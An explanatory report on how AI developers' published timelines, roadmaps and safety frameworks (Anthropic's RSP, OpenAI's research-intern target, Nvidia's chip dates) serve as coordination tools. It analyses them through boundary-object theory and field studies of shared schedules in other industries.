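# Published timelines and roadmaps as coordination tools in frontier AI development

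## What timelines and roadmaps are, and who publishes them

A timeline is a statement that ties events or capabilities to dates. A roadmap is a document that sets out a sequence of goals, usually dated, and how they depend on one another. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish both, as do the firms that sell them chips, in forms ranging from a page on a company website to a chief executive's remark on a livestream. Other people then plan around the dates. A safety team may postpone one project to finish another, and a data-centre builder has to decide when the electricity must be on site. A published date can therefore serve as a coordination tool by helping people who do not take orders from one another fit their work together.

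Most of these dates come from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. California defines the term in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a tracker of AI legislation. Under that law, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law thus uses the amount of computing as a stand-in for a model's ability, and a state agency must review the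 definitions every year.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a written framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These documents are generally called frontier safety frameworks. The first RSP paired levels of AI ability with the protections each would require. Since February 2026, the policy has also required a public list of dated safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

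Four audiences read such dates: staff, regulators and lawmakers, partners, and rivals. Anthropic (2026) explains in its roadmap that many of its goals need staff to work together across departments and reporting lines, and all full-time employees get an unredacted copy. Regulators and lawmakers use the dates to judge what is coming and how soon a rule must be ready. Partners (chip makers, cloud firms, investors and customers) often have to spend money well before a product exists. Rivals also read the dates, sometimes because the publisher wants them to. Anthropic, for example, hopes that other developers will publish goals of their own.

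One firm can belong to two of these audiences. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft run the newest systems from the chip maker Nvidia in their clouds and also design their own AI processors. Each can use an Nvidia launch date to work out when to prepare its data centres and what its own chip will have to compete with.

### Forecasts, targets, commitments and thresholds

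Two statements that give the same date can commit the speaker to very different degrees. Software managers have long known this problem. McConnell (2006), in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, observed that executives who ask for an "estimate" often want a commitment, or a plan to meet a target. In McConnell's usage, an estimate is a prediction of how long a project will take or what it will cost. A target is a desirable business objective, such as having a new version ready for a trade show in May. A commitment is a promise to deliver defined functions at a specific quality level by a certain date. The three dates can differ. A manager who privately estimates August may set June as the team's target and promise the customer October.

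AI developers also make statements about events that no single company controls, and set rules that apply once a model reaches some level of ability, so this report uses four terms. A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen, whether or not anyone is trying to bring it about. A target is a dated goal that the speaker is working towards and may miss without breaking a promise. A commitment is a promise that others may rely on, and breaking it calls for an explanation or a penalty. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers required safeguards, regardless of when a model reaches it.

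| | Is the speaker trying to bring it about? | May others rely on it? | Does a date or an event trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Not necessarily | No | A date |
| Target | Yes | No | A date |
| Commitment | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Capability threshold | The safeguards, yes; the ability, not necessarily | As far as the policy promises the safeguards | An event |

Relying on a statement, in this sense, means having grounds for complaint if it fails. People often act on forecasts without relying on them in this way. A farmer who cuts hay because the forecast was dry has no claim against the weather service when it rains.

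The RSP contains commitments of both the dated and the event-driven sort. In the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company undertakes to publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. That promise runs on the calendar. Another begins with an event and then starts a clock: within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly, Anthropic must publish an analysis. The company's own record gives an idea of how strictly a commitment can bind. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists the points on which it fell short of the first RSP, and one is a round of evaluations that finished three days after the required three-month interval. Nobody would report a three-day slip in a forecast as a failure of compliance.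 (Anthropic's remedy was to lengthen the interval to six months.)

### The definitions applied to real statements

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company was aiming for an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* also quoted Altman's caveat: "We may totally fail at this goal." These goals are targets because OpenAI set dates for them, worked towards them, and warned others against counting on them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the intern goal met on September 6, 2026, and kept the 2028 date.

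One entry in Anthropic's roadmap is worded like a promise but is a target, because the RSP describes roadmap goals in general as "not hard commitments". The entry, which carries the date December 15, 2026, uses the words "We will develop and publish" about a policy proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. A reader who has seen the roadmap but not the RSP could easily mistake the target for a commitment.

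The RSP's threshold for automated research has no date. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research. Anthropic commits to obtaining an external review if the public Risk Report on a model that crosses the threshold omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. Several of the other measures listed beside the threshold come from the roadmap and are therefore targets. The policy also lists stronger protections for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to promise on its own.

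Anthropic also forecasts when the same ability might arrive, calling it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" in its roadmap. If that forecast is wrong by three years, the threshold stays the same. But a threshold is harder to check than a date, because someone has to judge whether a model has crossed it, while anyone can tell whether December 15 has passed. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

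The chip maker's statement is the shortest: "Rubin Ultra. Second half of '27." Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, gave that date for a future system in a March 2025 speech, transcribed in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. Nvidia is plainly trying to release the system then, but whether others may rely on the date is less clear. Huang told the audience that customers need two or three years to arrange land, power, capital and engineering teams, which is why Nvidia shows its roadmap that far ahead. Asking customers to buy land based on a date suggests that they can count on it. Yet a keynote is not a contract, and by the definitions above the date is a target. A year later, Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia gtc 2026 keynote* noted that the date was still 2027.

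The last statement comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said on the October 2025 livestream that it was possible that deep learning systems were "less than a decade away from superintelligence". He defined superintelligence as systems smarter than humans across a large number of critical actions. Although OpenAI is working in that direction, the statement is a forecast because it describes where a whole technology may go and doesn't assign anyone a task. It is also a very weak forecast, because reaching 2035 without superintelligence would not refute the claim that it was possible.

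### The same words to different readers

These labels describe what a speaker has committed to, but readers often apply their own. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes a spoken version of OpenAI's dates in which Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have the intern by the following September, which is the language of forecasting. A writer at The Information called it a "very specific prediction". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes Altman in a single sentence as both laying out "deadlines" and "predicting" the result. The two words imply quite different obligations for OpenAI, because a deadline is something it can be late for.

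Readers can treat Nvidia's date for Rubin Ultra, "second half of '27", as a forecast or as a commitment. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company told investors that its statements reflected what it knew that day and that, except as the law required, it assumed "no obligation to update" them. An investor who applies the same caution to the Rubin Ultra date will treat it as a forecast and weigh it against others. A cloud firm that has already spent money leasing a site and reserving electricity for Rubin Ultra racks will treat the date as a commitment and want an explanation if the racks arrive in 2028. It may have no legal claim unless it also has a supply contract.

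### Why a date coordinates at all

Dates matter to all these people because their tasks depend on each other. A project that needs several things at once can start only when the last of them is ready. Suppose an imaginary developer wants to launch a model and needs chips to run it on, a power supply for the chips, completed safety tests, and a notice to a regulator whose waiting period has run out. If the four are ready on days C, P, S and N, the launch day is

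launch = max(C, P, S, N).

Everyone plans for June 1. The chips, the tests and the notice are on time, but the power connection comes 90 days late, on August 30. Suppose the chips cost $1 million a day from delivery, and the developer keeps 20 testers on hand at $2,000 a day each.

| Item | Ready | Idle until launch | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | June 1 | 90 days | $90 million |
| Safety tests | June 1 | 90 days | $3.6 million |
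| Regulator's notice | June 1 | 90 days | A fresh filing if the model changes meanwhile |
| Power supply | August 30 | None | None |

The three groups that met the date gained nothing by it, and the developer has lost $93.6 million. Suppose the power company knew about the delay on March 1. If it tells only the developer's construction manager, who tells no one else, the chips still arrive in June and sit unused. If it announces the new date to everyone, the chip supplier can serve another customer first, and the testers can take other work or use the extra three months to test more. The electricity comes no sooner, but the developer still saves most of the $93.6 million, provided that the contracts allow the others to reschedule.

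Real projects show the same dependence. OpenAI describes model development as a chain from designing an improvement, through building tests and catching unsafe behaviour, to the main training run, and notes that a failure at any step "can constrain the entire loop". In a video in its March 2026 keynote, Nvidia (2026) put the cost of delays in building AI data centres at "billions in lost revenues" a month. Nvidia sells the equipment and profits when customers hurry, so the figure is best read as a sales argument, though idle chips are expensive.

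A joint launch date is also less likely to hold than the date of any single item it depends on. If each of the four items has a 90 percent chance of being on time, and the chances are independent, the launch has about a 66 percent chance (0.9^4). At 80 percent each, the chance falls to 41 percent, so the launch will probably be late even though every supplier can honestly report that it will probably be on time.

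The parties could exchange dates privately, but four parties make six pairs and ten make 45, and each pair would have to talk again after every change. A public date reaches everyone at once. It also lets each party know that the others have seen it, which matters because each party's best plan depends on what it expects the others to do. Testers who suspect that the power will be late have a reason to start late. If the chip supplier suspects that the testers will start late, it has a reason to ship late, and the launch can slip even though every party could have met the date. A public date removes this guesswork only if the parties believe it. If they all privately add three months, or each adds a different number, they again have to guess what the others will do.

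A capability threshold specifies what a developer will do when a model reaches a certain ability, but it doesn't give the engineers who must build the safeguard a deadline. Anthropic addresses this by linking its targets to a forecast. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by the time its models can automate the work of large research teams, perhaps in early 2027, and two of those goals have a target date of January 1, 2027. If the models reach that ability sooner, the threshold applies immediately, whether or not the safeguards are finished.

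## Boundary objects: one document, several readings

Sociologists have found that people who read the same date as a forecast, a deadline or a promise can often work together, provided they share something that each can use for their own purposes. They call this a boundary object. It can be a map, a form, a museum specimen or a schedule. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer set out the idea in a study of a museum, and researchers on organisations later applied it to product development and to schedules.

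### The museum in Berkeley

Annie Montague Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) used letters, field notebooks and other papers to reconstruct how the museum worked between 1907 and 1939.

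The people who kept the museum going wanted different things from it. Grinnell hoped to show that changes in the environment drive natural selection, which required detailed records of the animals in the same places over many decades. Alexander wanted to record California's wildlife before farms and towns replaced it. She paid the salaries, approved the expeditions and contributed more than 20,000 specimens, but took little interest in the theory. Amateur collectors enjoyed the trips and hoped a link with science would help conservation. Trappers wanted money for the animal skins they supplied. The university's administrators cared about funding and prestige, and Grinnell once had to console Alexander after the president valued her museum in dollars.

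These differences affected the work. Trappers tended to kill an animal with a blow to the head, and Alexander complained in 1911 that two skulls had arrived broken. One zoologist told the researchers that without a label "a specimen is just dead meat", and a skin was useless to Grinnell, however good its condition, if it had no note of where and when the animal died.

Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success partly to standard methods. Grinnell wrote precise rules for preserving animals, labelling them and keeping a field notebook. An amateur could follow these rules without knowing any evolutionary theory, because they covered how to do the work but not why. Star and Griesemer credit the rest to boundary objects, namely the specimens, the field notes, the maps and even the state of California. Everyone could agree to preserve the state's animals with proper labels, even though a collector's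 job was done once a specimen was well labelled, while Grinnell was only starting a long argument with other scientists.

The study concludes from this that "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work." The sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon had earlier described how a scientist recruits allies by recasting their concerns to fit the scientist's own programme. In Berkeley, several parties were doing this to one another at once, and each had to respect the others' interests or lose their help. An AI developer that publishes a roadmap is in a similar position. It can hope that suppliers and regulators will plan around its dates, but they will use those dates to serve their own plans.

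The conclusion has limits, because the people at the museum did agree on some things, such as what to write on a label and where the collecting area ended. Those who didn't care about preserving California took part for money. Star and Griesemer also acknowledge that their account is biased towards managers, since the papers of the director and the patron survive in a central archive and those of many collectors do not. They studied only one museum, which succeeded. Their study shows that people can cooperate without agreeing on their aims, but not how often they will, and other researchers have since documented shared schedules that failed.

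### The definition and the four types

Star and Griesemer define boundary objects as objects that are used in several social worlds and meet the information needs of each. A social world is a group with its own work and its own view of that work, such as amateur collectors or university administrators. A boundary object is "plastic enough" for each group to adapt, yet sturdy enough to keep a single identity wherever people use it. It is "weakly structured" when the groups use it together and becomes "strongly structured" when one group uses it alone.

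The contrast between weak and strong structure is central to the definition. The shared version has little detail, and each group adds what its own work needs. At the museum, amateurs and conservationists drew maps of California with campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists drew the same outline but shaded it by life zone, an ecological classification of habitats.

By definition, a boundary object can mean different things to different groups, a property sociologists call interpretive flexibility. It must also keep enough of its structure for those groups to recognise it as the same thing.

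The study distinguishes four types of boundary object. The last column of the table adds an example of each from an AI developer's planning.

| Type | What it is | At the museum | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | A collection with a standard index, from which each group takes what it needs | The specimens | A shared database of test results |
| Ideal type | A simplified description that fits no single case exactly | The concept of a species | A diagram of the usual steps from training to launch |
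| Coincident boundaries | A common outline that each group fills with different contents | The state of California | A launch date at the end of every team's plan |
| Standardised form | A fixed set of fields that lets scattered groups report in the same way | The form that collectors completed for each animal | A monthly status report on each safety goal |

Star and Griesemer did not mean the list to be complete, and they expected real cases to mix the types. A dated roadmap is one such mixture. Its dates work as coincident boundaries, because testers and salespeople can both plan towards June 1 while doing different tasks in the months before it. Its descriptions of future systems are closer to ideal types, since nobody has built those systems yet.

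An ideal type can be useful without being accurate. In an essay reprinted in German in the posthumous collection *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017), Star recalls the nineteenth-century physiologist David Ferrier, who circled the areas for different functions on a map of a monkey's brain and then copied the circles onto a drawing of a human brain without adjusting them. She compares this to explaining the traffic of Cleveland with a plan of the Paris metro. The drawing was still a great success as a shared reference for physiologists and clinicians, and each group adapted it when it needed an accurate map for an experiment or an operation. A rough date can similarly start a conversation between two teams. But a builder who orders a substation based on a rough date risks losing money, much as a surgeon who cut where Ferrier's drawing indicated could have killed the patient.

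### When the shared object is a schedule

Drawing on fieldwork among information technology consultants, Elaine Yakura applied the idea to schedules in *Charting Time* (2002). Yakura's examples include the Gantt chart, which shows each task as a horizontal bar running from its start date to its end date. Yakura calls such charts temporal boundary objects.

Groups on the same project hold different assumptions about time. A consultant who bills by the hour, for example, sees a week as an amount of paid work. The client's accounts department may think of the same week as the one before the quarter closes, when it can't spare anyone for training on a new system. A chart gives both of them something visible to point at. Before the work begins, people use it to negotiate who does what and when. Afterwards, they can use it to judge how the project went and explain why it ran late.

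On this account, timelines are flexible because each group can read its own concerns into a bar, and robust because the bar's dates are the same for everyone. People who disagree about what "testing" includes will rarely disagree about when it is scheduled. Consultants and their clients can also settle a misunderstanding at the next meeting, but most readers of a public AI roadmap have no such opportunity.

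### What a deadline has to do at each boundary

Some differences between groups are much harder to bridge than others. *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (Carlile, 2002) reports observations of four departments that depended on one another to create and manufacture a high-volume product. Knowledge in each department was localised (it concerned that department's own problems), embedded (it was part of how people there worked) and invested (they had put effort into acquiring it). Someone who has spent years perfecting a method therefore stands to lose something when a colleague's problem requires a different one.

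In *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, Carlile (2004) turned this into a scheme of three boundaries, each harder to cross than the last. People transfer knowledge across a syntactic boundary, translate it across a semantic boundary and transform it across a pragmatic one. The working-paper version illustrates the scheme with a car company's development of a new engineering tool.

A single safety deadline can meet all three. Suppose an AI developer's plan contains the line "Safety tests complete: June 1", and testers, a training team, a launch team and lawyers all work from it.

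At a syntactic boundary, the groups already agree on what the words mean and need only the same information. Even so, if June 1 appears in the plan as 6/1, an office in London may read it as January 6, or the testers may move the date to June 8 in their own calendar without updating anyone else's. Transferring knowledge here means getting the deadline to every group in the same form and keeping it current. A common date format and automatic notice of changes will usually be enough.

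A semantic boundary is harder to notice, because everyone has copied the line correctly. The testers consider the tests complete when they have run all 400 and recorded the results. The launch team takes "complete" to mean that every serious fault has been fixed, and the lawyers take it to mean that they have a signed report to send to a regulator. On June 1 the testers announce that they have finished and found 12 serious faults, so the launch team can't launch. Translation means making these different meanings explicit early enough to act on them. The groups could replace the single line with three: tests run by May 11, fixes retested by May 25, report signed by June 1. People outside a company have even less chance to ask what a word means, and readers have disputed the meaning of Anthropic's goal for ASL-3 security, one of the levels of protection in its RSP.

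Clear definitions do not help at a pragmatic boundary, where one group can succeed only if another gives something up. Suppose the testers learn of a new kind of attack and ask for three more weeks to test for it. To keep the June 1 date, the training team would have to hand over the finished model on April 6 instead of April 27 and abandon an improvement it has worked on for months. Both teams understand the problem, but to solve it, at least one of them has to change how it works. The training team might hand over an unfinished version on April 6, and the testers might rewrite their tests to run again automatically on each later version. Carlile calls this transformation because both sides end up with knowledge and methods they did not have before. The deadline can help only if each team can see from it what its choices would make the other give up, and if both can propose changes to it,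 since a team with no control over the date can only comply or miss it.

A public page that states a goal in one sentence with one date works well for transfer. It supports translation only to the extent that it defines its terms, and transformation needs people who can bargain with one another. Carlile's cases come from manufacturing, where the departments of a firm share an employer who can make them negotiate. Rival AI developers have no common employer, and a developer cannot order a regulator to change its practices. The scheme therefore probably understates how hard it is to coordinate separate organizations through a roadmap.

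### Star's complaint

The term spread after 1989. Scholars applied it to textbooks, performances and computer operating systems, and audiences at Star's lectures kept asking whether everything was a boundary object. In *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), Star complained that most users of the concept had concentrated on interpretive flexibility and neglected its other parts. People can interpret any object in more than one way, so a definition based only on interpretive flexibility would include every object.

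Star restores two further conditions. A boundary object takes its form from what the groups need to work together, so they must have some joint work for it to serve. The groups must also move back and forth between the vague version they share and the detailed versions they use on their own. Her example of a weak use of the term is the American flag. Pointing out that people see different things in it doesn't, in her view, take the analysis very far. She would rather study the people who make, advertise and distribute flags, and how they arrange their work. She also thought the concept was most useful at the scale of organisations. A single word is usually too small to count, though one on the Rosetta Stone might have qualified while archaeologists and philologists were deciphering it together.

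The stricter definition keeps "boundary object" for cases of joint work, which makes it possible to ask whether a roadmap coordinates anybody or only gives people something to talk about. It excludes cases where investors and lawmakers react to AI dates without doing any joint work with the company that published them. One could object to this exclusion because their reactions can move a great deal of money, but the term "interpretive flexibility" already covers their different readings.

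Star also found that people's reports of using a shared tool can be unreliable. In the early 1990s she visited biologists who were sequencing the genome of a worm, to see how they used a new computer system for sharing data. Several laboratories told her they were using it, but when she arrived they could not always find it, and some said they were just about to use it. She came to see this as a misunderstanding rather than a lie. The biologists liked the program but did not know how to make it a reliable part of their work. Employees who sincerely say they use the company roadmap may be in the same position.

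### A test for roadmaps

Star thought it unseemly to tell others how to use her concept, and she offered no checklist. Her conditions nevertheless suggest four questions about an AI developer's roadmap:

- Do at least two groups with different work depend on one another to reach the goal?
- Does each group keep a more detailed plan of its own?
- Can the groups recognise the same goal and date in all these plans?
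- Can a problem in one group's plan change the shared roadmap, and does a change to the roadmap lead the groups to alter their plans?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the roadmap is a boundary object for those groups. If people only read, comment on or react to it, it is an announcement, though it may still have large effects. A company that moves up its launch after reading a rival's date has planned in detail around that date, but the two companies aren't working together and neither will tell the other about a delay.

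The answers hold for particular groups at a particular time. In the preface to the German collection, Geoffrey Bowker, Star's partner and co-author, writes that the real question for her was when something is a boundary object. Star expected boundary objects to change over time. Administrators often try to standardise them by closing the gap between the loose common version and the detailed local ones. Whatever does not fit the new standard ends up in a leftover category, and people who work on the leftovers may create new boundary objects. For instance, if managers let teams plan only around the public milestones, staff whose safety work has no milestone may start a separate list.

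Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap works as a boundary object for the company's own staff, if Anthropic describes its use correctly. Its goals involve several departments, and all staff can read them. For example, policy staff would presumably draft the proposal on independent evaluators due in December 2026, while security staff would have to consider what outsiders could safely see. Each group needs its own task list, and the public entry gives them a common title and date. Because the goals are only targets, Anthropic can change an entry when a team runs into trouble. The roadmap is just an announcement to a rival that reads the public version and shares none of the work.

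The remark by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that superintelligence might be less than a decade away clearly fails as a boundary object. It has interpretive flexibility, since an investor may see an opportunity in it and a lawmaker a warning. But it doesn't divide work between groups, so no team could report that its part was late, and OpenAI would have no entry to correct.

OpenAI's goal of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 is harder to classify. The company's teams clearly depend on one another, and the goal had a name and a month that every team could recognise. But a chief executive can announce a date on a livestream without any team having planned its work around it, and the different readings in the press are evidence only of interpretive flexibility. OpenAI's later declaration that it had met the goal does not show that teams used it to coordinate, because a company can reach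 a target without organising its work around it. Better evidence would be internal plans from two teams that both cite the September date, and a record of one team changing its schedule because the other had fallen behind.

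## What field studies found when schedules crossed group boundaries

Outsiders rarely see one AI team change its plans because another has fallen behind. In other industries, researchers have studied this by sitting in on meetings, interviewing staff and reading the charts on office walls. Their studies cover telecommunications equipment, insurance software, computers, mechanical engineering, theatre and prenatal care. None took place at a frontier AI developer. Most follow a single organisation or project, and few compare projects with and without a shared schedule. They can show how a schedule helped or failed in a particular case, but not how often schedules help.

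The result seems to have depended on whether the groups could talk to one another, whether their interests conflicted, who had authority over the schedule, and whether anyone kept it up to date.

### Whether the groups meet

Sapsed and Salter (2004), in *Postcards from the edge*, studied a programme that a major computing corporation ran across the United States, Europe and Japan, involving functions such as production, services, sales and information technology. They interviewed 33 programme managers at six sites and analysed the tools meant to coordinate it, including integrated timelines, online status reports and modular roadmaps. They argue that such tools fail as boundary objects, and that people tend to avoid them, when there is no chance to meet face to face or when it is unclear who answers to whom.

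Sapsed and Salter attribute the weakness to the tools being marginal to each group's work. A sales manager with a busy week, for example, has little reason to open a shared timeline first. The study's interviewees were the managers who ran the programme, and the people who ignored the timelines may have had reasons that those managers didn't know. The study also covers a single programme, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from distance and how much from unclear authority.

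Engineers who do meet can depend heavily on a shared document. Kathryn Henderson's 1991 paper on design engineers, which a software engineer quotes and discusses in Surfing Complexity's *Conscription devices, boundary objects, and GDocs* (2020), describes meetings to which nobody had brought the drawings. When the discussion faltered, someone would sketch a copy on the whiteboard or leave to fetch the originals. Henderson called the drawings conscription devices because they helped recruit people into the work. A welded joint in a drawing is part of the structure to a designer and labour to the workshop. If the welders suggest a shape that needs fewer welds and the designer adopts it, the drawing contains some of the welders' knowledge. Testers could improve a schedule in the same way if somebody asked them, for example by pointing out that a job given two weeks on the chart takes four.

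Written comments can serve some of the purposes of a meeting. Surfing Complexity gives a first-hand account of circulating a specification as an online document that colleagues could comment on. Potential users asked for more scenarios, and neighbouring teams raised worries about misuse. This is one person's anecdote, but it suggests that being able to respond may matter more than being in the same room.

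Research on distributed software teams suggests the same. Pries-Heje and Pries-Heje followed a project split between Denmark and India that used Scrum, a method in which a team plans its work one short, fixed period at a time and meets often to review it. They concluded that Scrum worked so well because it provided communication and social integration as well as control and coordination. McCarthy, O'Raghallaigh and colleagues (2020), in *Building bridges, burning bridges*, found that the effect of boundary objects in distributed teams depended partly on whether members were willing to address their differences in structure, identity and culture. They also found that the objects could help a team argue constructively. So distance alone probably does not explain why people in the computing corporation avoided their timelines.

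Specialists in roadmapping hold that making a roadmap together matters more than the finished chart. According to the University of Cambridge's *Technology and Data*, treating a roadmap as a mere artefact can limit its value, because it represents an organisation's collective understanding and aspirations. The links between items stand for dependencies and for "social contracts" between the people responsible. Cambridge Roadmapping, a website on the method, emphasises workshops, where participants move paper notes around a large template, and says little about software. *On 'self-facilitating' templates for technology and innovation strategy workshops* (Phaal, Kerr and colleagues, 2016) covers how to design such templates.

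The claim fits what Henderson saw, but its advocates teach the method and offer the claim as advice from practice. Testing it would require comparing teams that drew up a roadmap with similar teams that were given the same one. None of the field studies described here made that comparison.

Agreement reached in a workshop can also hide doubts. *Roadmapping as process* describes Motorola's original 1987 method, which required a "minority report" alongside each roadmap a group had agreed on. An engineer who thought a date was two years too early could record the objection without blocking the plan, and later readers could see that the date had been disputed.

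### Who has authority over the schedule

Authority is unusually clear in a theatre. Researchers interviewed six people who worked on a Toronto production in 2003 and studied its prompt book, in which the stage manager keeps the script, schedules, ground plans and cue lists. The stage manager alone ran the schedule, and everyone knew whose consent a change required. The professions measured the play in different units. The director counted pages and expected to rehearse five a day, while lighting and sound cues were timed to the second. Actors never speak at exactly the same pace twice, so the stage manager adjusted about 80 cues during each performance. When the show's pace had changed enough to move a cue by a couple of words, the stage manager first got the agreement of the director and the designer concerned.

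In *Rethinking the role of roadmaps in strategic planning*, Güney and Taylor (2014) used ethnographic research in corporate research and development to examine how people talked about a development plan and its roadmaps and timelines. Through these documents, staff negotiated who owned which area of knowledge and who had authority over a joint strategy. Once a choice was in the plan, it looked more solid and took priority over the alternatives. A disagreement about whose task comes first on a chart may therefore be about who runs the project.

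Managers can also impose a deadline to end a debate. Kaplan and Orlikowski (2013), in *Temporal Work in Strategy Making*, saw this succeed once and fail several times at "CommCorp", their name for a large maker of communications equipment. They spent eight months there in 2002, just after the market for fibre-optic equipment had collapsed, following five projects, conducting 91 interviews and observing 34 formal meetings.

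The staff disagreed about the past and present as well as the future. Some saw CommCorp as an optics company that should wait for the market to recover. Others saw its history as one of serving all kinds of communication needs, which would justify abandoning optics. Kaplan and Orlikowski use the term "temporal work" for the effort to settle such differences by linking views of the past, present concerns and the future into one account. People could act on an account if it was coherent, plausible and acceptable to those involved. They didn't have to be convinced by it, but they did have to agree to abide by it for the time being.

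The table sets out what happened when each of the five projects came up for a decision.

| Project | Aim | How the decision came about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savior | Combine networking and computing | The leader imposed a deadline after months of debate | A radical plan on a limited budget |
| Multiservice | Carry new services over old and optical equipment | A leader avoided reviews until he had a customer | Funded |
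| Last Mile | Faster connections to end users | Long meetings failed to merge the team's views, and the board told it to resolve them | A plan without optics |
| Module | Speed up the delivery of content | The team quickly agreed to meet one business unit's needs | Funded, with later extensions moved into Savior |
| Lightwave | An optical switch for regional networks | The board tied its support to market estimates, which then fell | Funding halved, then withdrawn |

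The Savior project is the clearest case of a deadline that helped. The team had spent months comparing their idea to the businesses of Dell, Intel and Motorola without choosing a direction. The project's leader then set a deadline and told them to pick one group of customers and build something for it. He admitted that this might not be the right direction, but it got the team moving.

On Multiservice, the head of the steering committee had the formal power to put the project on the agenda and did so several times. One of its leaders had no proposal that would satisfy the project's critics, so he found reasons not to present one. In July he objected to the short notice. In September he said he was still waiting for some analysis and that the email announcing the meeting must have got lost. The deadlock ended only after he and a new co-leader worked out a more modest plan and found a telephone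 company willing to test it.

From these cases, Kaplan and Orlikowski conclude that a deadline can bring people to a decision only if they have already worked out an option that enough of them can accept. They decline to generalise from five projects. They also report that the projects whose members did the most temporal work departed furthest from the company's existing strategy. That finding is weaker because the researchers rated the amount of temporal work themselves, already knowing how each project had turned out. The degree of change was also assessed in hindsight, based on how participants described the projects.

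### When the groups want different things

Unlike the members of the theatre company, who all wanted the play to open, the projects at CommCorp competed for money, and people could use a forecast against a rival project. In December 2001 the review board renewed Lightwave on condition that the team watch the market estimates and change direction if demand fell further. Estimates of the future market for optical switches ranged from millions of dollars to several billion. A marketing manager then produced an analysis with a much smaller figure, which caught the board's attention and helped opponents challenge the project's funding. The board halved the budget in May 2002 and withdrew the rest in November. One director said the company could not have started Last Mile without taking money from Lightwave.

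The analysis may have been right, since the market was collapsing. But the condition had made the budget depend on one forecast, so everyone with a stake in the budget had a reason to care about the number. A board that ties money to a forecast can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who will produce the forecast and what data they will use.

Later research on temporal work looked at groups that had no common employer. *Temporal Work* (Bansal, Reinecke and colleagues, 2022) introduced a special issue of *Strategic Organization* with seven articles. The paper widened the definition of temporal work to include any effort to change the assumptions about time and patterns of timing that shape strategic action, such as setting a deadline or persuading people that a matter is urgent. Six of the articles are qualitative empirical studies, in settings that include a family business advisory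 firm, mental health care after Hurricane Katrina and the restoration of the Palace of Westminster, the seat of the British Parliament.

Planners at Westminster linked an undesirable future to a desirable one. The prospect of fire or another disaster made people with different priorities expect to regret a delay, which helped to speed up planning and win formal approval for the work. Fear of a bad outcome does not show what pace is safe, however, and someone who wants a project to move faster has an incentive to exaggerate the danger of waiting.

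Groups can sometimes do without a common schedule. In an article summarised by Bansal and colleagues, Susan Hilbolling and colleagues studied a project led by a Dutch city in which several organisations tried out ways to reduce crime. The partners kept their own timetables, worked together when these happened to line up, and temporarily left some partners out when they did not. Their separate efforts stayed aligned because they shared a picture of what they hoped to build, which they made concrete in a demonstration space. This arrangement suits work that can proceed in separate episodes, but it would not help a developer whose chips, electricity and safety tests must all be ready on the same day.

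### Whether anyone keeps it up to date

Barrett and Oborn give the most detailed account of a shared document that stopped working. For *Knowledge sharing in cross-cultural software teams* (2007), they conducted 42 interviews and followed a Jamaican financial group for two years as it built a new insurance system. They published the research as a journal article in 2010.

The group had set up its own software company and hired experienced managers and developers from India to run it. Consultants had already written a specification of what the system should do. After a month, the developers decided they could not build from it because they knew too little about insurance in Jamaica. Analysts from the group's insurance company then joined them. The Indian developers treated the specification as instructions to turn into code, while the Jamaican analysts treated it as an outline and filled the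 gaps from what they knew of the users.

This difference was useful for the first few months. The two groups discussed problems together, the leader gave a weekly prize to the most helpful member, and the team changed the specification when reinsurers (firms that insure insurance companies) asked for new information on risk. An international computer firm agreed to market the system.

About halfway through the nine-month contract, the leader began setting weekly deadlines and put up Gantt charts in the offices and meeting rooms. When analysts said that users needed something different, he said there was no time to change the specification. The team noted users' suggestions but did not act on them. The developers, also under pressure, stopped teaching the analysts, and each side began to blame the other's national culture. The team delivered the system a year late, and the insurance company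 still had not managed to put it into use when the research ended.

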